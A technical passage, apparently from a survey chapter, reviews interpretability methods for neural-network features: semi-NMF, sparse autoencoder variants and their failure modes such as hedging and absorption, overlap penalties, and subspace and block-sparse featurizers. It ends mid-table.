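Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used such a constraint when they applied semi-NMF to the neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 features per layer. Their algorithm alternates between calculating the directions that best fit the current codes and multiplying each strength in those codes by a non-negative factor, which keeps the strengths from becoming negative. They also kept only the largest weights in each feature, which limits it to a small group of neurons.

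MLP neurons had been difficult for early SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports "mixed success" on MLP layers because many SAE features were never active. In one SAE with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough for an automated method to interpret.

Shafran and colleagues first tested whether their features detected concepts. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, described each feature based on the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. The researchers found the highest cosine between the feature and any token's activation vector in each sentence, then averaged these values for each group. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the matching group's average to the neutral group's, so averages of 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of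 log 2, or about 0.69.

More than three-quarters of the semi-NMF features scored above zero. Overall, they scored about as well as public SAEs or better. They also did better than SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same activations with the same number of features.

In the second test, steering, Shafran and colleagues added or subtracted a feature at seven strengths while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the feature's supposed meaning, and only the best result for each feature counted. Semi-NMF outperformed the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about a chosen concept.

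The comparison with public SAEs is somewhat uneven. Shafran and colleagues compared all 100 features from a small semi-NMF dictionary with 100 drawn at random from a much larger SAE dictionary. A small dictionary has to concentrate on the most common patterns, which may be easier to describe and steer. The SAEs with 100 features are a fairer comparison in that respect, but that is an unusually small dictionary for an SAE. The results show that semi-NMF works well at this scale, but Shafran and colleagues did not test dictionaries of 500 features or more, and say that larger ones would require further engineering.

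### What neurons shared by the weekdays do

Semi-NMF also shows shared neurons more clearly than lists of active neurons do, because it weights the neurons within each feature. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven days of the week all shared a core group of neurons, and that each also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays, while unrelated features shared few neurons with any day.

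Shafran and colleagues tested what these groups do by amplifying each one separately in GPT-2 Large and measuring how the logit for each day's name changed. A logit is a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
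| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared core raised the logits for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The core therefore seems to represent days of the week in general, while the other neurons determine which day it is.

This gives two ways to describe the same activations. The days could be seven features with oblique directions, because each includes the shared core. If the core and a day's own neurons contributed equally, the cosine between any two days would be 1/2. Or there could be eight features on separate neurons, one for days of the week in general and one for each day. Their directions would be perpendicular, but their codes would be correlated, since the general feature would be active whenever any day was. The experiment somewhat supports the second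 description, because the core has a consistent effect of its own.

Even then, the effects of the particular days would not be independent. Each day's own neurons lowered the logits of almost all the other days, so features that share no neurons can still have opposing effects on the model's output.

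## Sparse autoencoders as non-orthogonal dictionaries

ICA can't return more directions than a layer has units, and the semi-NMF dictionaries that Shafran and colleagues tested had at most 400. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return tens of thousands of directions for a layer with a few thousand units, so they can't all be perpendicular to each other. Some of this overlap may come from the network itself. But SAE training can also tilt directions towards each other when the true features are perpendicular, so an angle in an SAE's dictionary isn't necessarily evidence about the network.

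### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a code z, then rebuilds x from the code:

z = σ(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

As before, the rows of the encoder W are read directions and the columns of the decoder D are write directions. b and c are biases, and σ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries of the code to zero. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call the entries of the code "latents" to distinguish them from the features they are supposed to capture. The distinction matters because a latent's direction can mix several features.

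Training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty S(z) with weight λ:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

Most versions add a term that revives latents that have stopped activating.

The L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths in the code. It drives weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks the others. For a single feature of strength 1 whose direction has length 1, the loss at latent strength z is (1 − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.4 gives a strength of 0.8.

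TopK avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of each code. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest entries across a batch of b inputs, which fixes only the average number of active latents per input. For example, suppose k = 2 and two inputs have codes (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0.5). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 1 from the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only 2 from the second. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing entries across the batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent during training and sets entries below it to zero.

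In each of these designs, the researcher chooses L0, the average number of active latents, directly through k or indirectly through λ.

### How sparsity identifies more directions than dimensions

The previous section gave an example of three features that ICA could not separate in a layer with two units: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (1/2, √3/2) and f₃ = (−1/2, √3/2). If at most one of them is active at a time, every activation vector lies on one of three rays from the origin, which point in the feature directions. If two are sometimes active together, some points fall between the rays, but the rays stay visible as long as each feature often occurs alone. If all three are usually active, the points form a cloud with no visible rays.

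Accurate reconstruction alone would not identify these features. An SAE with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a ReLU can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. But it needs two active latents to reconstruct f₂, while the true dictionary needs one, so training favours the true dictionary only because it also encourages sparsity.

Klindt and colleagues use compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to work out how sparse the codes must be. For a known dictionary, the bound is k log(m/k) units for k active features out of m, up to a constant, which is the same as for the nonlinear readout described earlier. Ignoring that constant, a layer with 2,304 units could have about 465 of 65,536 features active at once.

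An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Classical sparse coding alternates between finding a sparse code for each input with the current directions and adjusting the directions to fit those codes. In theory, this can recover the true directions except for their order and scale. Non-orthogonal directions make the task harder. According to a result that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, the number of features that can be active at once is on the order of 1/μ², where μ is the largest cosine between two directions. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 100 features for μ = 0.1 and 4 for μ = 0.5.

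### Why oblique features need a separate encoder

SAEs replace the slow first step of sparse coding with one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity. In the simplest version, called a tied SAE, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each latent has the same read and write direction.

A tied encoder can't avoid interference between non-orthogonal features. If f₁ and f₂ both have strength 1, it reads 1.5 for each, so the rebuilt vector is 50% too long. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) describes three ways to compensate without making the directions orthogonal: a bias, a change in the length of the read direction, or a separate read direction. The table shows how each affects the reading of f₁.

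| Encoder | f₁ and f₂ active | Only f₁ active | Only f₂ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct strength | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tied | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tied, with a bias of −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tied, shortened to 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Separate read direction (1, −0.58) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A bias or a shorter read direction can correct the interference only on average, while the separate read direction is right in all three cases. In an overcomplete dictionary, though, no single read direction is right for every combination of features. When f₁ occurs with f₃ instead of f₂, its ideal read direction is (1, 0.58), so a fixed encoder can't be exact for both pairs. This is one reason ordinary SAEs fall short of the recovery that compressed sensing allows, as Klindt and colleagues note. Encoders with an extra layer do better, and matching pursuit, which the next section covers, chooses latents one at a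 time.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of scientific paper abstracts. In one SAE, with 9,216 latents for 1,536 dimensions, each latent's read and write directions started out parallel, but after training the average cosine between them was 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees. The two directions tended to be more similar for latents whose write directions were far from all the others, as we would expect if the encoder reduced interference.

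However, O'Neill and colleagues describe this correlation as slight, so a latent's distance from its nearest neighbour explains little of the gap. For two directions 60 degrees apart, like f₁ and f₂, the ideal read direction is 30 degrees from the write direction. A single neighbour could account for a 55-degree gap only if it were 35 degrees away. Many smaller overlaps could together produce the same gap. Correlations between the codes could also produce it, because the best linear readout depends on both the dictionary and the covariance of the activations.

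### Shrinking and vanishing features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a closed-form solution for a tied SAE. They make several assumptions:

- The features are independent, never negative and equally likely to be active.
- Features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.
- The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, and no biases or L1 penalty.

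Under these assumptions, Cui and colleagues state that the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error. But even an SAE with the right directions often gets the feature strengths wrong. In their first example, two features point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. In their second example, three features 120 degrees apart have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They prove that full recovery is guaranteed only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together.

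Much of this loss occurs before the SAE receives the activations. Opposite features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same vector as the first feature alone with a strength of 0.2, so no method could tell these cases apart. In the second example, equal amounts of the three features cancel out, so the sparsest correct description of the activations is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The tied encoder causes only the further change from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0).

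The claim that the true directions are optimal also seems too broad. The four directions along the axes reconstruct every vector in a plane exactly, while the three true directions in the second example do not. So the true directions are not the best solution for reconstruction when the autoencoder has a ReLU and a fourth latent.

### What a wrong L0 does to the directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied correlated codes using artificial activations whose true features were all perpendicular. Any overlap between latents that matched these features therefore had to come from training.

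Their smallest model had five features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature but none of one another. The added components were negative when the correlations were negative. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

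An SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features in one latent. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 20% of inputs and occur together on another 20%, and the SAE has no biases and can use only one latent per input. With the correct dictionary, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.2. Tilting the second latent 32 degrees towards the first feature makes the SAE slightly worse at reconstructing the second feature alone but much better at reconstructing both together. The average error falls to 0.08, and the two latents are 58 degrees apart instead of 90.

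Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the codes and a true L0 of 11.

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixed correlated features, most severely for common features |
| 11 | the latents matched the true features |
| 18 | some latents were degenerate mixtures, but many were still correct |

Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which can favour an incorrect dictionary. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with the wrong directions had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

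Changing L0 later in training did not always correct the features. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect ones. JumpReLU was less sensitive to the choice, because a wide range of penalty weights led to an L0 near the true value.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions as a proxy. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the SAEs did best on a set of over 100 sparse probing tasks at around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be mixtures of features, and steering with such a latent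 would change several features at once.

In one layer of Gemma, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially low ones. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

A more basic problem is that the measure relies on features being nearly perpendicular. If a network represents dogs and wolves with similar directions but the two rarely occur together, a low L0 would give each latent a negative component of the other feature. This could make the two features look more perpendicular than they are. The agreement with sparse probing is therefore important, because probing doesn't require any particular angles between features.

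### Hedging and absorption

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the effect of a low L0 as a form of feature hedging, in which an SAE mixes correlated features because it lacks the capacity to represent them separately. Hedging also occurs when the dictionary has too few latents. For example, an SAE might have a latent for French text but none for accented letters. Accents are common in French, so tilting the French latent towards them would reduce the average error. The latent would then also respond weakly to accented words in Polish.

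Feature absorption can occur even when the SAE has enough latents. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, give the example of a latent for words that start with S. It may fail to activate on "short" because a latent for that word already encodes its first letter. The general latent then represents "starts with S, except for 'short'".

Both the L1 penalty and TopK encourage this. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features of strength 1, the SAE can represent a word that has both features in two ways with no error.

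| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Angle between the two latents | 90° | 45° |

The absorbed version is sparser by either measure. Jin and colleagues prove the same for a general pair of latents. They argue that absorption happens because these methods assess sparsity separately for each input and do not make an SAE represent a feature with the same latent every time.

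Hedging improves reconstruction and adds a cosine with the same sign as the correlation between the features. Absorption makes the code sparser and adds a positive cosine. It also makes the codes misleading, because "starts with S" and "short" seem never to occur together, even though "short" starts with S.

### Penalising overlap

If absorption makes latents overlap, discouraging overlap might prevent it. Korznikov and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with OrtSAE, which finds each latent's most similar neighbour in the decoder and penalises the cosine between them. Comparing all pairs in a large dictionary would take too much computation, so the search runs within blocks of latents and only on some training steps.

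Jin and colleagues' alternative, C2R, also looks for each latent's nearest neighbour, but its penalty takes account of how the two latents are used across a batch. For latents i and j, the penalty is

cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

when the cosine is positive, and zero otherwise. Here ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths over the batch.

The second factor can reverse the preference for absorption. For example, if ten of 100 words that start with S are "short", the L1 penalty is 110 with separate latents and 104 with absorption. But ‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖ is 13.2 with separate latents and 14.0 with absorption. Separate latents have the lower sum because the general feature mostly occurs without the specific one. If more than half the words were "short", absorption would have the lower sum. Jin and colleagues found that the condition for their guarantee held in 88.1% of the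 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

They compared the methods on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 60 to 120. C2R had less absorption than either BatchTopK or OrtSAE, and split general features into narrower ones less often. It reconstructed the activations about as well as BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption and splitting but reconstructed the activations less well. Jin and colleagues credit OrtSAE with reducing absorption and preserving reconstruction, but not with solving splitting.

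C2R and OrtSAE had similar average cosines between nearest neighbours, both well below BatchTopK's. This is weak evidence of better features, because both methods penalise this cosine directly. The reduction in absorption is stronger evidence. However, C2R did not make latents noticeably easier to interpret, and it was no better than BatchTopK on a benchmark that tests whether changing one attribute leaves others unchanged. It beat both BatchTopK and OrtSAE on two other intervention tests, including the targeted probe perturbation that Liu and Han used for ICA.

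Both penalties apply whether an overlap comes from absorption or from the network's own features. If two true features are 60 degrees apart, both penalties will push their latents further apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may interfere with distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) also treats overlap as a defect. It uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about fitting many points into few dimensions, to show that h directions in d dimensions can be arranged so that no pair has a cosine above √(20 ln h/d). For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this limit is 0.29. The paper concludes that public SAEs are unreliable because their largest cosines often exceed the limit. But the lemma establishes only that a nearly perpendicular arrangement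 exists, not that the network uses it, and a single pair of truly similar features would push the largest cosine above the limit.

Their own SAE design relies on the same assumption. It activates latents until the code is as long as the activation vector, which is correct only if the active features are perpendicular. For f₁ and f₂ at strength 1, the activation vector has length 1.73, but the correct code has length 1.41.

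### Orthogonality among latents that are active together

Costa and Tolooshams argue that an overlap has no effect on reconstruction unless both latents are active. They define the effective interference between two latents as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ]

where E[zᵢzⱼ] is the average product of their strengths. Two latents with a cosine of 0.9 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero.

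This helps explain what a tied SAE learns. Let S be the set of active latents on some input, and D_S their directions, each of length 1. The best possible code for those latents leaves an error perpendicular to all of them:

D_Sᵀ(x − D_S z_S) = 0

A tied encoder without a bias gives z_S = D_Sᵀx. Combining the two equations gives

(D_SᵀD_S − I) z_S = 0

If the same latents are active with different strengths on enough inputs, this can hold for all those inputs only if D_SᵀD_S = I, so the active directions must be perpendicular. Latents that are never active together don't appear in the same equation, so this argument doesn't require them to be perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams also prove that, for two active latents, a small training step reduces any overlap unless their contributions to the reconstruction are identical.

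They tested the prediction on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using four kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary increased, while effective interference rose and then fell. In tied SAEs without biases, latents that were often or strongly active together had cosines that were negative or close to zero. Adding a bias, letting the read directions change length, or untying the encoder allowed some of these cosines to become positive.

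The untied SAEs had the largest positive overlaps, but each latent's read direction picked up little of other latents' write directions. Positive and negative interactions between latents accounted for about 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the rebuilt vectors. Overlap is therefore a substantial part of how ordinary SAEs rebuild activations.

The theory assumes a fixed set of active latents and nearly optimal codes, which trained SAEs only approximate. It also describes the latents an SAE has learned, not the network's own features. Costa and Tolooshams caution that positive interference does not necessarily make the latents more accurate or easier to interpret.

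### When an angle reflects the network

All the SAEs in that experiment used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the differences in the angles between their latents came from the SAEs. Therefore, if an SAE was tied or had an overlap penalty, a cosine near zero between latents that are often active together is weak evidence that the network's features are perpendicular. If the SAE had a low L0 or too few latents, or if one latent has absorbed the other's feature, a positive cosine is weak evidence that the features are not perpendicular.

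An angle between two features is more likely to reflect the network rather than the autoencoder if it stays the same when researchers raise L0, enlarge the dictionary and untie the encoder. It should also recur when the autoencoder is trained from different random initializations, which a later section discusses. To check for absorption, researchers can look for inputs where the general feature is clearly present but its latent is inactive.

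Correlated features are the hardest case because similar SAE latents could reflect either the network's own directions or an artifact of the SAE. The autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text represented words that occurred together with similar directions. But an SAE with a low L0 would learn similar latents for those words even if the network's directions for them were perpendicular.

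Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using inputs that contain one feature without its usual companions. In the calculation with two perpendicular features, activations for the second feature alone lie along its true direction, 32 degrees from the tilted latent. For real concepts, researchers could compare otherwise similar texts with and without a feature, keeping its companions out of both, and average the difference in activations. If the directions found this way for two correlated features are still oblique to each other, hedging can't be the cause. This test works only for features that people can already recognise and that sometimes occur without their companions, so it can check only some of the angles in an SAE's dictionary.

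## Features that occupy subspaces

Most of the methods so far return single directions, but a direction may be the wrong unit for some features. A sentence usually mentions only one day of the week, so a network can give the seven days overlapping directions in a small subspace with little risk of interference. It can also keep that subspace orthogonal to the ones it uses for other information. If a network arranges its features in groups like this, with overlap only within each group, a method that looks for whole groups might describe the network better than one that looks for single directions.

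### Why groups might separate

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tested this idea in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of feature strengths and rebuilds it with a ReLU. Huang and Hahn used 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. In each group, independently of the other, no feature was active on 25% of inputs, and exactly one, picked at random, was active on the rest.

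The trained model put each group in a five-dimensional subspace. Directions overlapped within a group but were perpendicular across groups. The ReLU can remove most of the interference between features that are never active together, but not between features that often are. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusivity may therefore be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity, which does not distinguish between features.

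The separation weakens if the groups are rarely active together. When Huang and Hahn made each group inactive on 75% of inputs, both groups were active on only 6% of inputs instead of 56%, and directions from different groups began to overlap.

Too few dimensions can also break it. In another experiment, the model had four groups, with 5, 15, 5 and 15 features.

| Dimensions | Variance left unexplained | Arrangement |
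|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6% | the two groups of 15 overlap |
| 12 | 6.6% | groups perpendicular |
| 16 | 1.6% | groups perpendicular, with some perpendicular directions inside groups |

When the model had ten dimensions, the larger groups overlapped because their features are rarer. Each of these features is active on 5% of inputs, compared with 15% for features in the smaller groups.

The same limit applies to real networks. A layer with 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 1,152 mutually perpendicular planes. If a language model represents more than 1,152 variables in that layer, each in its own plane, some of the planes must overlap.

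### Learning a perpendicular partition

Huang and Hahn also developed a method for finding such groups from activations alone. It multiplies every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix R and cuts the result into pieces, one for each subspace. For each piece, it finds the nearest neighbour among the corresponding pieces of other activation vectors. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, with RᵀR = I

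where hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is piece s of the rotated vector n, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that subspace.

Suppose a layer with three units has three mutually exclusive features in the horizontal plane and two on the vertical axis. Each activation vector is the sum of one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the vectors lie on three rays, so each has a close neighbour. If the method wrongly pairs the vertical axis with a horizontal one, the vectors spread out over a plane and their nearest neighbours are further away. For 10,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.00005 on a line of length 1, but about 0.005 in a square with sides of length 1.

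Minimising these distances also makes the subspaces less dependent on one another. Total correlation measures the dependence among several variables:

C = Σₛ H(Xₛ) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a variable is, and C is zero if the subspaces are independent. An orthogonal matrix leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the separate subspaces lowers C. Statisticians can estimate entropy from the logarithms of nearest-neighbour distances. The link between the method and C is only approximate, because the method minimises the distances rather than their logarithms.

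Huang and Hahn's method has no whitening step, so its subspaces are always perpendicular, even if the network's own groups are not. ICA has a similar aim for single directions, but it can return oblique ones because it includes a whitening step.

To choose the sizes of the subspaces, the method starts with many small ones. During training, it estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much information one subspace carries about the other. It divides this by the pair's total number of dimensions and merges pairs that score above a threshold. In the toy model with four groups and 12 dimensions, pairs from the same group scored about 0.5 and all others below 0.03, so the method recovered the correct groups. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close to correct, but training sometimes got stuck.

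Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces in language models by replacing an activation vector's component in one subspace with its value from another input that differed in one respect, such as the previous word. If a single subspace holds that information, only replacing the component in that subspace should change the model's output much. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when one has nearly all of it.

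On five tests in GPT-2 Small, the average coefficient was 0.71. It was 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE latents, at most 0.38 for PCA and 0.21 for a random partition. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. But they report the settings that worked best on these same tests, which favours their method. Before any adjustment for subspace size or variance, the SAE clusters concentrated the effect more than their method did on two of the tests.

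The subspaces often had a consistent meaning. In one layer, four of them represented the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that falsely stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the field. The model gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time and otherwise usually gave the answer it had learned in training. Replacing Planck's name throughout with an invented one leaves the model with no learned answer. When they copied the activations in a single 256-dimensional subspace from this altered prompt, the model always gave the prompt's answer. Copying the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted only the false statement had no effect.

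This is good evidence that a perpendicular partition can separate different kinds of information, but weaker evidence that the partition matches the groups the network uses. In language models, the smallest subspaces had 32 dimensions, far more than the two needed to represent weekdays as a circle, and some had no clear meaning. Huang and Hahn suggest that their assumption of strong orthogonality may be one reason.

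### Blocks that can overlap

Block-sparse featurizers find smaller groups and let them overlap. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced them in June 2026 as SAEs whose dictionaries consist of blocks of b directions. If D_g is the matrix of directions in block g, and z_g is the list of b numbers that the code assigns to it, then

x ≈ Σ D_g z_g, summed over the active blocks

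The length of z_g, called the block norm, measures how strongly the feature is present, and the direction of z_g distinguishes different versions of the feature. The method keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. For example, if three blocks have codes (3, 4), (4.5, 0) and (1, 1), their norms are 5, 4.5 and 1.4. With k = 1, only the first block remains, even though the second has the largest single number.

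Fel and colleagues built three versions:

- The vanilla version has a separate encoder and decoder and does not restrict the directions.
- The Grassmannian version makes the directions inside each block perpendicular. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, multiplied by a single learned number.
- The group lasso version shortens every block's code by a fixed length instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks. If that length is 1, (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), while any code shorter than 1 becomes zero. A penalty on the sum of the norms encourages sparsity.

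None of these versions restricts the angles between blocks.

Fel and colleagues first used artificial data made by adding together lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted its presence. That block reconstructed 93 to 97% of the shape's variance on average, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

In DINOv3, an image model, the true features are unknown and larger blocks always improve reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries by how many bits they need to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because the description lists each active block rather than each active latent. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239, although both codes contain 30 numbers if the blocks are three-dimensional. Larger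 blocks require more numbers per block, which eventually cancels the saving. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than those from SAEs at every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

Blocks of up to 16 dimensions had an average stable rank of about 3. Stable rank is a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest axis, so a circle has a stable rank of 2. This measure can understate the number of dimensions that matter, as it does for a block from InceptionV1, another image model.

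InceptionV1 has neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide up the orientations similarly, but Fel and colleagues found one block that responds to all of them. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution goes around one loop once, a second loop twice and a third loop three times. The loops account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each loop lies in its own plane, so 89% of the variance lies in six dimensions. If each loop is a circle, however, the stable rank is only about 3.4.

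Two blocks in DINOv3 tracked brightness and shadows in computer-generated scenes, regardless of which of twelve objects the scene contained. In the image generator SDXL, changing the position within a block for pretzels changed the kind of pretzel generated. The SDXL results are selected examples rather than a measured comparison with other methods.

### When blocks split a feature

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, August 2026) tested the Grassmannian version on a harder artificial dataset with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were straight lines and half were curved shapes, with four active at a time. On average, the best block for each feature explained 77% of that feature's variance, compared with 36% for the best single SAE latent.

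Much of this gap came from comparing groups with single latents. When Jerpelea and Ananthram grouped the trained SAE's latents by how often they were active together, the SAE's score rose to between 60 and 65%. But when the features themselves were correlated, the scores for these groupings fell to 41% and 59%, while the block method stayed at 77%.

Some features still split between two blocks. The two blocks first learned similar subspaces, then moved apart until nearly perpendicular, each representing a different part of the feature. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this, and with k = 8 instead of 4, every feature split. Each feature fit in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits came from training rather than the features. The angle between two blocks is therefore a poor guide to whether they represent separate features, since perpendicular blocks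 may represent parts of the same one.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a rule called Tournament Top-K, which goes through blocks in order of their norms and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. If the overlap between two blocks becomes large, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. The rule raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%. However, the rule would also exclude a real feature whose subspace strongly overlaps with that of another active feature.

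The problem also appears in real image models. Jerpelea and Ananthram report that most of the features they examined in CLIP and DINOv3 were spread over several blocks, so they had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect.

Labels can help keep a concept within a single block. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used outlines of labelled objects to choose each block's starting directions and to guide training. For object categories left out of the guidance, the best single block detected 66% of the images containing the object, compared with 59% for a version with the same training objectives but ordinary starting directions, both at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The improvement is modest, and the method requires people to decide in advance what some of the blocks should represent.

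### Subspace-aware autoencoders for language

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity suits language less well than images. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) nevertheless apply a similar design to language models and give a theory of why ordinary SAEs break features up.

Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one latent for it. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 16 evenly spaced directions, even if strengths can be negative, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 158. With two active latents, two perpendicular directions reconstruct the whole circle exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a d-dimensional feature of length t, using k < d latents with an error of at most ε requires at least

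C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. The bound assumes that the feature varies continuously. Seven fixed points for the days of the week would never need more than seven latents.

An L1 penalty can cause splitting even when enough latents are allowed, for the same reason it encourages absorption. Representing a point takes less total strength with one direction through it than with two perpendicular ones. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding directions through such points to a complete set of perpendicular ones lowers the average loss under an L1 penalty, but they do not claim the same for TopK.

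Their subspace-aware SAE keeps the s groups with the largest norms and minimises

average ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_g ‖D_g E_g‖_*

where E_g and D_g are a group's encoder and decoder. The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. It also discourages splitting, because two groups that each cover part of a circle both have to represent the whole plane, so the penalty counts that plane twice.

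For one idealised case, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that every solution with the lowest possible average loss uses a single group and recovers the feature's subspace exactly. The proof assumes that:

- there is only one feature and no noise;
- the feature is equally likely to be anywhere on a sphere of radius t in its d-dimensional subspace, where d is at least 2;
- the SAE can use one group per input, with at least d directions;
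- λ is between 0 and t²/d.

The guarantee does not cover several features at once, and it does not establish that training finds the best solution. It also identifies the subspace but not the axes inside it.

For several features, Dalili and Mahdavi assume that no direction in one feature's subspace has a cosine above μ with any direction in another's. If the subspaces are known and there is no noise, an older algorithm can identify which features are active, provided there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) of them. With μ = 0.1, that allows up to five active features. The subspace-aware SAE has no such guarantee, because it uses a simpler encoder.

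The methods differ in which angles they fix and which they leave free.

| Method | Directions inside a group | Angles between groups |
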